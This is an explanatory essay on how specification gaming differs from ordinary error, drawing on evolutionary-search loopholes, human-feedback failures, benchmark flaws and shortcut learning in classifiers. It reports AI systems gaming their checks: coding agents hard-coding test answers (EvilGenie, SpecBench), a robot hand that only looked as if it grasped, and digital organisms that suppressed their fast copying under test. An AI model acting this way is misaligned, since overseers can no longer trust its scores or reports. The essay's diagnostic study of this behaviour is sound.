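Adding a missing condition can open a new loophole. Lehman and colleagues include an account by Peter Krcah, who wanted to breed simulated creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall, motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. Each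 had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot, which had started closest to the ground, swung high into the air.

Software tests can also omit a necessary condition. GenProg is an evolutionary program that repairs faulty code by trying changes and keeping those that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, presumably because no human programmer would have needed that check.

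Popov and colleagues also avoided the error-prone bonuses by starting some attempts partway through the task, from positions that an already trained controller had reached. From there, even random movements sometimes led to a stacked brick, so the plain reward of 1 or 0 was enough. This method needs someone or something that can already do at least part of the task.

### Wrong assumptions about the environment

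A reward can describe success correctly and still go wrong if the environment does not work as the designer assumes. Simulated robots often exploit such mistakes. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which Cheney and co-workers evolved soft-bodied robots to move. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps when a robot had only a few cells. Evolution produced robots with very few cells. In a single large step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for contact. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing the cells upwards, and the added energy let the robots vibrate quickly across the floor.

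The researchers fixed it by setting a minimum body size, damping contact with the ground and changing how the simulator chose its time steps. In another case, William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a search that scored each arrangement with the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

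Designers can't list the bugs in advance because they may not know of them. An evolutionary algorithm playing the Atari game Q\*bert found a sequence of moves after which the first level never ended and it kept scoring points. This raised the best score on record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug, although people had been playing the game for decades.

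A learner can satisfy its objective by the wrong means even without a fault in the physics or the scoring. In 1997, students' programs in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin played each other at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The students were supposed to produce skilful players, and the tournament counted wins. One entry was an evolved neural network that named squares in a way that let it pick one extremely far away. Networks that did this at the start of a game often won, because their opponents' programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

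The winning network received only the board position, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. The students had assumed that a program would lose only by being outplayed, but the evolutionary process kept networks that won, regardless of how they did it.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem behind simulator bugs can also arise in the real world, because it comes from a false assumption, which a designer can also make about real equipment. A system for directing traffic, for example, might exploit a security flaw in the road network's software. Some evidence also comes from real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a physical chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it got worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected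 to the main circuit. Those parts had apparently been affecting the rest through their electromagnetic fields, which a human designer would not normally have considered.

### Fallible judges

Some goals are easier to recognise than to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula, but the robot's flips were clumsy. They got better flips by having a person watch pairs of short clips and choose which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. The person made about 900 choices in less than an hour.

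A person can't watch everything a robot does during training, so the researchers used the choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good a piece of behaviour would look to people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a score, and adding these up gives a total, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. The predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

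exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the totals are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is about 0.73. As with the traffic-light tiles, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, which here is the clip the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model to lower this loss over all the choices so far.

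Up to this point it is ordinary supervised learning, with pairs of clips as inputs and human choices as labels. But the reward model's output then becomes the robot's reward, and training changes the robot's policy in whatever way raises that reward. The two kinds of training run at the same time, and the person keeps judging new clips as the robot's behaviour changes.

In one task, the researchers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object, but it learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The same selection by score can explain this, though OpenAI describes it as tricking the evaluators. Some early clips would have shown the hand in front of the object by chance. On a flat screen, these looked more like grasping than clips with the hand off to one side, so the evaluators presumably preferred them. The reward model then gave that position a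 higher score, and training the policy on that score made the position more common. This wasn't reward tampering, because the hand didn't move the camera or change the record of the evaluators' choices. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

The reward model may have predicted the evaluators perfectly in this case, since the mistake was in their judgements. A different failure occurred when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Pong, a simple tennis-like video game. To test their method, they replaced the human evaluators with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score, so the judgements were correct. They collected all the judgements at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies. The reward model had been trained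 only on early play and had captured only part of what the game rewards.

Collecting judgements throughout training helps with the Pong problem, because evaluators can correct the reward model as the agent's behaviour changes. It would not have helped with the robot hand, because evaluators watching the same view would have kept preferring the wrong clips and reinforcing the error.

### Selection without a motive

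Selection can produce behaviour that looks like deliberate deceit. Charles Ofria, another contributor to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, studied digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and sometimes mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, the system tested the new organism in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rate of copying rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly elsewhere.

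Ofria then made the test inputs match those of the normal environment. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria deleted the fast copiers that showed their speed in the test, so those that did not show it survived, though no part of the system aimed to deceive him.

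The dolphin that tore up litter to earn more fish shows that the pattern does not depend on computers. Eveleth, in *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*, identifies the animal as Kelly, who lived at a marine park in Gulfport. The trainers gave the same reward for every piece of litter, regardless of size. A plastic bag handed over whole would earn one fish, but torn into, say, eight pieces, it could earn eight. The trainers had noticed that Kelly often swam straight to the bottom of the pool, but they found Kelly's store of litter under some rocks only when they drained the water to replace some glass.

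Eveleth suggests that Kelly planned ahead and understood that the store had to stay hidden. Ted Turner, who runs the dolphin centre in the Bahamas where Kelly later lived, explains dolphins' behaviour in general by which actions have brought them rewards in the past. Kelly may well have planned, but planning isn't needed to explain the tearing. If small pieces brought fish as reliably as large ones, a dolphin that sometimes tore its litter would have got more fish and come to tear it more often. Giving fish according to the size of the litter would have removed that advantage.

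## What separates gaming from a high error rate?

Specification gaming and a high error rate both leave the designer without the wanted result. To tell them apart, the designer has to judge each result twice, once by the stated objective and once by the intended outcome. The traffic-light task offers an example of all four combinations. (Its cases and figures are still invented.)

| | Intended outcome met | Intended outcome missed |
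|---|---|---|
| Stated objective met | Success: the tile contains a traffic light, the label is "yes", and the model answers "yes" | Gaming: the model submits an empty answer, and a faulty checker gives it full marks |
| Stated objective missed | Lucky success: the annotator overlooked a traffic light and wrote "no", but the model answers "yes" | Ordinary error: the tile contains a traffic light, the label is "yes", and the model answers "no" |

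The checker in the gaming example is a practice program on the designer's own computer. It scores whole submissions, and a bug makes it give an empty submission credit for every tile.

Tests of AI-written code are known to reject some correct solutions. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Software project maintainers examined fixes that the tests had rejected for 27 problems and found acceptable ones for only one problem. The two figures are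 compatible because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR counted rejected fixes that a maintainer would have accepted, in a small sample.

The gaming cell also contains cases that are not gaming. If the annotator and the model both overlook the same traffic light, the model's answer matches the label but is still wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking, at a high level, as scoring well on the proxy and badly on the true reward, which would also cover this coincidence. Distinguishing gaming from coincidence requires knowing why the model gave its answer.

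### Splitting the intended loss

The table sorts single answers. For a whole model the designer needs averages, and the average loss by the intended standard splits into three parts:

L\*(f) = L̂(f) + [L(f) − L̂(f)] + [L\*(f) − L(f)]

intended loss = training error + generalisation gap + specification gap

Here f is the trained model, or the policy if the learner is an agent. A wrong tile counts as 1 and a right tile as 0, so each average is an error rate.

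- L̂(f) is the average loss on the training examples, by the stated rule.
- L(f) is the average loss by the same rule over everything the source might produce.
- L\*(f) is the average loss over that same source by the intended standard, such as a careful person's judgement of each tile.

Like the earlier two-part sum, this one holds by definition, because L̂(f) and L(f) are each added once and subtracted once. The specification gap extends the sum from the stated rule to the intended one. It can be negative if the stated rule is stricter than the designer's wishes and produces many lucky successes.

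Test error on fresh examples only estimates L(f), so test error minus training error is an estimate of the true generalisation gap, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out.

The specification gap also requires both losses to be on the same scale. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines the equivalent gap for rewards and warns that it changes with the proxy's units. The tile losses meet this requirement because both are shares of tiles. For the CoastRunners boat, one measure is game points and the other is finishing the race, so the subtraction is meaningless until someone decides how many points a finish is worth.

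### Learner A and learner B

Learner A is the traffic-light classifier, with its training error of 2% and its generalisation gap of 1.5 points. Careful people now go through the 10,000 fresh tiles again and find that 400 of the model's answers are wrong, or 4%:

2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4%

The last half point comes from 90 fresh tiles with wrong labels. On 70 of them, the model made the same mistake as the annotator and was marked correct. On the other 20, the model was right but was marked wrong. Careful judgement therefore puts the number of wrong answers at 350 − 20 + 70 = 400, compared with 350 when the labels are used.

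Learner B is an agent that works through practice puzzles. It selects tiles and submits its selection, and its reward is the share of tiles that the faulty checker credits. An honest selection earns about 96%, because some tiles are hard, while an empty submission earns 100%. Trial and error leads B to submit nothing. Its stated loss is 0 on the training puzzles and 0 on fresh ones. But an empty submission leaves out every traffic light, and a quarter of the tiles contain one:

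0 + 0 + 25 = 25%

A classifier that answers "no" to every tile makes exactly the same mistakes as B, so it is equally useless, and someone who saw only their answers could not tell the two apart. The difference is that B achieved its stated objective, while the "no" classifier, which is scored by correct labels, failed at its own with 25 + 0 + 0 = 25%.

Real scoring programs have had flaws like this one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. Some of its airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. The benchmark also counted an empty response as a success. An agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.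 The researchers wrote the do-nothing agent themselves, so its score shows that the flaw exists but not that a learner would find it. GenProg's empty list, which passed as a correctly sorted one, is the closer match to B because it came from an evolutionary search.

### Doubling the data

Suppose each learner now gets twice as much training data. *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (2023) gives conditions under which the generalisation error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. If that holds for learner A, its generalisation gap halves.

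| Learner | Training error | Generalisation gap | Specification gap | Intended loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4% |
| A, twice the data | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.25% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25% |
| B, twice the data | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25% |
| Always "no", correct labels | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

The table keeps A's training error at 2%, though in practice it might rise a little because the same model now has more examples to fit. More data also can't remove the error that comes from a model being too simple for the task, which *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) calls approximation error. A's specification gap doesn't change as long as the new labels come from annotators with the same habits.

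Giving B more puzzles rewards it more often for submitting nothing. If B had not yet tried submitting nothing, the extra practice would give it more chances to do so, and its intended loss could jump from about 4% to 25%.

Extra data can help against gaming when it goes into the specification, as when people keep judging new behaviour to correct a reward model. But *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that many reward models can fit the same human judgements, even when those judgements are correct and unlimited, so the one that training produces may still be a poor proxy.

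### Reading the training score

A's training error of 2% understates its true error of 4%, but it is still a useful guide. B's training score is perfect even though one tile in four is wrong.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* shows the same thing with an actual learner. A simulated robot is supposed to carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, but its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug raises the count just as removing it does. After training, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 but had put nothing in the bin. A second robot, trained with a penalty for hiding dirt, also scored 23 but had put two pieces in the bin.

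A good training score with a useless result is not peculiar to gaming, however, since a network can also memorise shuffled labels.

An attempt at gaming can also score poorly. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the answers to particular tests into its program. Each time it did this for only a few of the tests, and some of the programs failed even the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues count these cases as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) counts only programs that pass the visible tests, on the grounds that a failed attempt has not exploited anything. The usual definition of specification gaming supports this narrower count, since it requires the behaviour to satisfy the specification. But a researcher who used it to measure how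 often agents try to game tests would miss the failed attempts.

### Mistakes that pay

When learner A misses a traffic light on a correctly labelled tile, its loss rises, so training discourages the mistake. Training reinforces learner B's misses because they are part of a submission that earns full marks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes this kind of selection in its definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimisation systematically shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy reward while true quality falls.

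Gaming differs from ordinary error in that the score rewards the mistake. A pattern in the mistakes is not enough to identify gaming, because ordinary mistakes often form patterns too. Learner A may miss mostly night scenes, and all the mistakes of the "no" classifier are missed lights.

A specification gap can also exist without rewarding any mistake. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. A checker that added five points to every submission would overrate all of them but still rank them correctly, so a learner could gain nothing from the flaw. Wahi therefore suggests comparing the gap after optimisation with the gap at the start. Before B comes across the empty submission, the checker scores B's work correctly and the gap is 0. Afterwards, the gap is 25 points.

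This comparison is good evidence in B's case but less clear in A's. Before training, A's answers are random, so they match about 45 of the 90 wrong labels and differ from about 45, which cancel out to a gap of 0. After training, the gap has grown here too, to 0.5. If A had recognised every traffic light, its answers would have differed from all 90 wrong labels, and the gap would have been −0.9.

A may agree with 70 of them because the same tiles are hard for people and models. Or the annotators may have tended to ignore lights seen from the side, and A may have learned to do the same because that lowered its loss. In that case, training rewarded some of A's mistakes, although A is an ordinary classifier that takes no actions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) applies the term reward hacking to a classifier that detected pneumonia using signs of which hospital a scan came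 from, but not everyone would use the term so broadly.

### Influence over the examples

Unlike A's answers, B's submissions affect what it can learn from, because they determine whether the reward depends on the tiles. Once B always submits nothing, it gets full marks on every puzzle and learns nothing more about traffic lights from further practice.

One learner can even change the scores of others. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that evolved computer programs and scored each one by how closely its output matched target outputs stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave perfect marks to it and to every other program in its generation. The other programs met the stated objective and missed the intended one without exploiting anything themselves.

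Still, gaming does not require this kind of influence. GenProg's empty list did not affect the tests that scored it. Wahi also discusses best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a question and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. The model does not change, and one question does not affect the next. Yet if each answer has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, a batch of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. The program will pick such an answer if the flaw earns it the top rating.

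Nor does influence always lead to gaming. The simulated car that always turns left shows only an ordinary failure to explore.

### Where the repair lies

The designer can reduce most of A's loss with more data or a better model. Neither helps with B. Its designer has to fix the checker so that it scores an empty submission tile by tile, like any other. B's reward for submitting nothing then drops from 100% to 75%, and honest selections score higher. In the program-repair experiments that Lehman and colleagues collected, changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviours eventually produced working programs.

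The division isn't clean. The last half point of A's error comes from mistakes in its labels, so removing it means correcting them, and B still has to learn to recognise traffic lights once the checker works.

The cleaning robot needed both kinds of repair. Its designer, Osei, penalized it for covering dirt and for still carrying a piece at the end. But random exploration seldom finds the whole delivery route, so Osei also mixed demonstrations of the route into the training data. In an earlier version, the training program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards zero. The final version stopped covering dirt but delivered only two of the four pieces in the time allowed. Most of the remaining problem was ordinary error, which more training might reduce.

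### A gap without gaming, and both failures at once

METR's review of AI-written fixes shows how large a specification gap can be, even when it can be explained without gaming. Four maintainers from three software projects judged 296 fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that had passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests.

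Some of the rejected fixes did not work or broke other code, but others had only quality problems, such as not following the project's style conventions. The tests do not measure style. An agent that writes a working but untidy fix misses part of what maintainers want without exploiting anything. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and METR notes that they had a single attempt and no feedback, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of what agents could do with better instructions.

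A flaw can also exist without any learner using it. If B had never tried an empty submission, the checker would have scored all its work correctly and B's specification gap would have been 0. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes a related point about formal definitions, that we can know a reward can be hacked without knowing how well a particular policy will perform.

A single system often both games its tasks and makes ordinary errors. Gabor and colleagues found that, of 145 problems with clear instructions, Claude Code solved 42.1% properly, made an honest but unsuccessful attempt at 35.2%, and wrote test answers into its program on 2.1%. On the remaining 20.7%, it used a rule of thumb that fitted many of the tests without solving the general problem. The researchers classify this as undesirable but not clearly as reward hacking.

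The sum can describe such mixtures. Suppose a third learner handles half its puzzles as A does and submits nothing for the rest, with the faulty checker crediting the empty ones. Its losses are the averages of A's and B's:

1 + 0.75 + 12.75 = 14.5%

Its loss on fresh puzzles is 1.75% by the stated rule, half of A's 3.5%, but by careful judgement it makes more than three times as many mistakes as A.

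### A diagnostic procedure

A designer can start to tell the two failures apart by checking the system's stated score on the training data. A poor score points to ordinary failure, and the designer can look for bad labels, unfinished training or a model that is too simple. An unsuccessful attempt at gaming can also leave a poor score, so the designer should still read some of the outputs.

If the score is good, one can draw fresh examples from the same source and score them by the same rule. A higher loss on the fresh examples suggests a generalisation gap, provided the source really is the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two well-known image collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and by 11 to 14 on the other, whereas chance would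 explain a difference of about one point. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Their three-part sum includes a "distribution gap" for such changes. The sum used here leaves out that term because it assumes a single source. It also leaves out the failure described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where an agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its reward was perfectly specified.

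Testing on new examples can expose gaming that depends on particular training examples. Gabor and colleagues hid up to ten test cases for each problem, and a program that just lists the answers to the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones. This kind of gaming shows up as a generalisation gap. But legitimate programs sometimes failed a hidden test too, for instance because they missed an unusual case, so *Countdown-Code* rightly says that such a failure is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

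Learner B passes this second check. On fresh puzzles it again submits nothing, and the checker credits every tile. Testing it on a million more puzzles would make the estimate of its stated loss more precise, but the estimate would still be 0. A held-out test scored by the stated rule measures only L(f). The specification gap is the difference between L\*(f) and L(f), so no amount of such testing can reveal it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) states the general principle that agreement on a distorted signal is not evidence of validity.

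The designer therefore has to measure the intended outcome independently. A person could compare a random sample of 100 of B's submissions with the tiles and would find about 25 wrong, without having to work out what B was doing. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise says that when a model cheats on an evaluation, the validity of the measurement depends on whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The designer can also test the checker by deliberately submitting nothing, much as Zhu and colleagues did with τ-bench. They applied a checklist of possible flaws to ten popular benchmarks and found seven in which a good score did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task.

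When checking by hand is too slow, a second set of tests can replace it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) shows coding agents tests of single features and withholds tests that combine those features. For a database program, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test requires both in one query. The written instructions call for such combinations, so the hidden tests add no new requirement. Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

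Zhao and colleagues count the whole difference between the two scores as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent may build features that work separately but fail together because it can't design a large program well. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models have larger gaps, which fits either explanation.

The designer can check whether a gap involves gaming by fixing the suspected flaw and scoring the same outputs again. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) labels a response as hacking if it earns the reward when the loophole is present but fails once the loophole is removed. With the checker fixed, B's empty submissions would drop from 100% to 75%, while A's answers would score the same as before. Scores from earlier in training can then show whether the behaviour spread because it was rewarded.

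The independent measure can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in two ways. In the first, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which put the share of tasks with tests that let incomplete work pass at 4.1%. In the second, experienced engineers put it at 9.4%.

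## Can an image classifier game its specification?

Researchers would disagree about whether learner A was gaming its specification if it had learned from its annotators to overlook traffic lights seen from the side. They have the same disagreement about several well-known classifiers that scored well for reasons their designers did not intend.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. As an example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy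 fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned to classify the shapes by position.

At least two other rules would have solved the original task. The network could have used shape, as people do, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules give the right answers on the training pictures, so those pictures contain no information about which rule the researchers wanted. Which rule a network learns then depends partly on its design. This network had separate parameters for each position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere, could not have learned this shortcut.

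Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by how widely they work, and a traffic-light classifier can illustrate this. In another invented case, all the tiles with lights came from a camera that left a faint smudge in one corner, and all the other tiles came from a clean camera.

- Answering "yes" whenever a tile contains a bright pixel fails even on the training tiles.
- Memorising the training tiles works on those tiles but fails on fresh ones from the same two cameras. This is overfitting.
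- Looking for the smudge works on fresh tiles from the same cameras but fails once someone cleans the lens. This is a shortcut.
- Looking for traffic lights works in all these conditions.

A larger collection of tiles from the same cameras would contain the same smudges. Real photographs have similar patterns even when the equipment works properly. For example, cows usually stand on grass, and some classifiers that recognise them there fail when a cow is on a beach.

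### The horse detector

The best-documented shortcut comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare systems for recognising 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag, a small watermark, near the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers on this collection in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. The other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger set of photographs.

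They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't. Over all 20 kinds of object, the older classifier scored 60% and the network 72%. On horses, however, the older classifier scored 80.45% and the network 81.60%, so a reader of the results would have thought them about equally good at recognising horses.

The researchers then calculated how much each pixel had contributed to each answer. Their method starts from the classifier's output and distributes it backwards through the calculation, step by step, so that the contributions of all the pixels add up to that output:

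R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

Here f(x) is the classifier's output for image x, and each R is the contribution of one of the image's d pixels. The largest contributions came from the horse and its rider for the network, and from the tag for the older classifier.

The researchers confirmed this by editing photographs. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older classifier no longer recognised the animal, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled the picture "horse".

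The tag can't explain the whole score, since most of the horse photographs don't have one. When the researchers grouped similar patterns of pixel contributions, they found that the older classifier also relied on horses with riders, and on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions. The network used a different shortcut, treating plain blue strips at the edges of a photograph as evidence of an aeroplane. Software had added strips to make each photograph square, and in the aeroplane photographs they were mostly plain blue.

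The tags went unnoticed for almost a decade. Testing the classifier on held-back photographs could not reveal them, because those photographs had tags too. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier had "overfitted" the collection, but overfitting usually means doing well on training data and poorly on new data, and this classifier did well on photographs it had never seen.

### Shortcuts in recent models

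Medical classifiers have similar problems. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes COVID-19 classifiers that did just as well on chest X-rays when researchers covered the lungs. It also describes a study in which a system detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of recordings.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether larger models with more varied training avoid such mistakes, using 194 publicly available models that match images with written descriptions. In one of the tests, UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as an urban type, such as a compact, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. The makers of UrbanCars pasted each car onto a street or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light for the city or a cow for the country. The two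 kinds of car, background and object give eight groups of pictures. A model that relies on the surroundings will do badly on a pickup truck next to a traffic light in a city street, so the researchers recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group.

The rank correlation between the models' sizes and their ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 0.68, where 1 means larger models always do better and 0 means size makes no consistent difference. The correlation fell to 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue and to 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on their worst UrbanCars group. There are only two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the 31.2% score suggests that the surroundings were misleading the model.

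Training data mattered more than model size. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the filtering. That may be too strong, because the models being averaged could differ in other ways. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not extend to much bigger systems.

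Filtering also works best against cues that somebody has thought of. *SPELUNKA* (2026) calls finding a model's misleading associations an ongoing challenge, because nobody knows all of them in advance.

### Labels that measure something else

The labels in the horse collection were correct, because the photographs with tags did show horses. A classifier can also learn from labels that record something other than what its users care about.

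Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use an algorithm to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one that was widely used. Its stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care.

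They studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Their test was whether patients with the same score had, on average, the same outcome regardless of race:

average outcome of Black patients with score R = average outcome of White patients with score R

The algorithm predicted cost well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the case, notes that it did so equally well for Black and White patients. But it failed as a measure of health. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

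The cause was unequal access to care, so the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of treatment in a year and the other $7,000 (invented figures). A perfect predictor of cost will give the second patient a lower score. More data or a better model would only reproduce this difference more accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

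*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this problem "label bias". The remedy is to predict something closer to medical need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool is harder to classify. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that a team at the company began building programs in 2014 that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, covering some 50,000 terms from past résumés. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was marking down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The system also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral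 towards the terms it had found, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and it later abandoned the project. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Rudner and Toner treat Amazon's hiring tool as a case of misspecification. They write that Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, so it favoured candidates who resembled past employees over good candidates. Geirhos and colleagues instead class it as shortcut learning, because gender happened to predict past decisions. Dastin reports only that the models learned from résumés submitted to the company over ten years, mostly by men, and doesn't say what the label was.

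Whether the tool gamed its specification depends on what its training label recorded, and that detail is missing. If the label was "Amazon hired this person" and past hiring favoured men, a model that predicted it perfectly would still be unfair, and removing words from the model's vocabulary would not correct the labels. If the label accurately recorded who did the job well, the word "women's" was only a misleading cue, and more varied examples could have helped. Ordinary error also played a part, since Dastin's sources said the tool often recommended unqualified people and returned results almost at random.

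### Does the pole count?

Somebody had to decide how to label even the traffic-light tiles. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 training tiles show only the pole of a traffic light, and that the annotators marked all of them "yes" (these figures are also invented). A model that learns this convention perfectly makes no mistakes on these tiles according to the labels. But if the designer wanted only tiles that show the lamps, the model is wrong on all 300, or 3% of the total. Adding more tiles labelled by the same annotators would reinforce the convention.

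Public information about how companies settle such cases is incomplete. In the help page *I'm not sure about the answer. What should I do?*, Google asks volunteers who label photographs to use their best judgement or skip the question when they are unsure. The original reCAPTCHA service showed visitors words that text-recognition software had failed to read, and relied on agreement between visitors to settle what each word was. Neither example concerns traffic lights, but both suggest that a label can be a record of how people tended to answer, without being based on a written rule.

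Whether such labels are wrong depends on what the designer wants. If the designer needs a driving system to find the lamps, "yes" is the wrong label for a bare pole. If the designer wants to predict which tiles most people would choose, the majority's answer is correct by definition, even if the majority is inconsistent about poles. A designer who never thought about poles may have no intention about them that the labels could match or contradict.

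### Correct feedback and the wrong lesson

Agents can take shortcuts too. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe systems that received correct feedback throughout training but competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Their definition requires that, in the new situation, the system still has the abilities needed for the intended task, and that its behaviour fits some other goal but not the intended one. They provisionally count a system as having those abilities if a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

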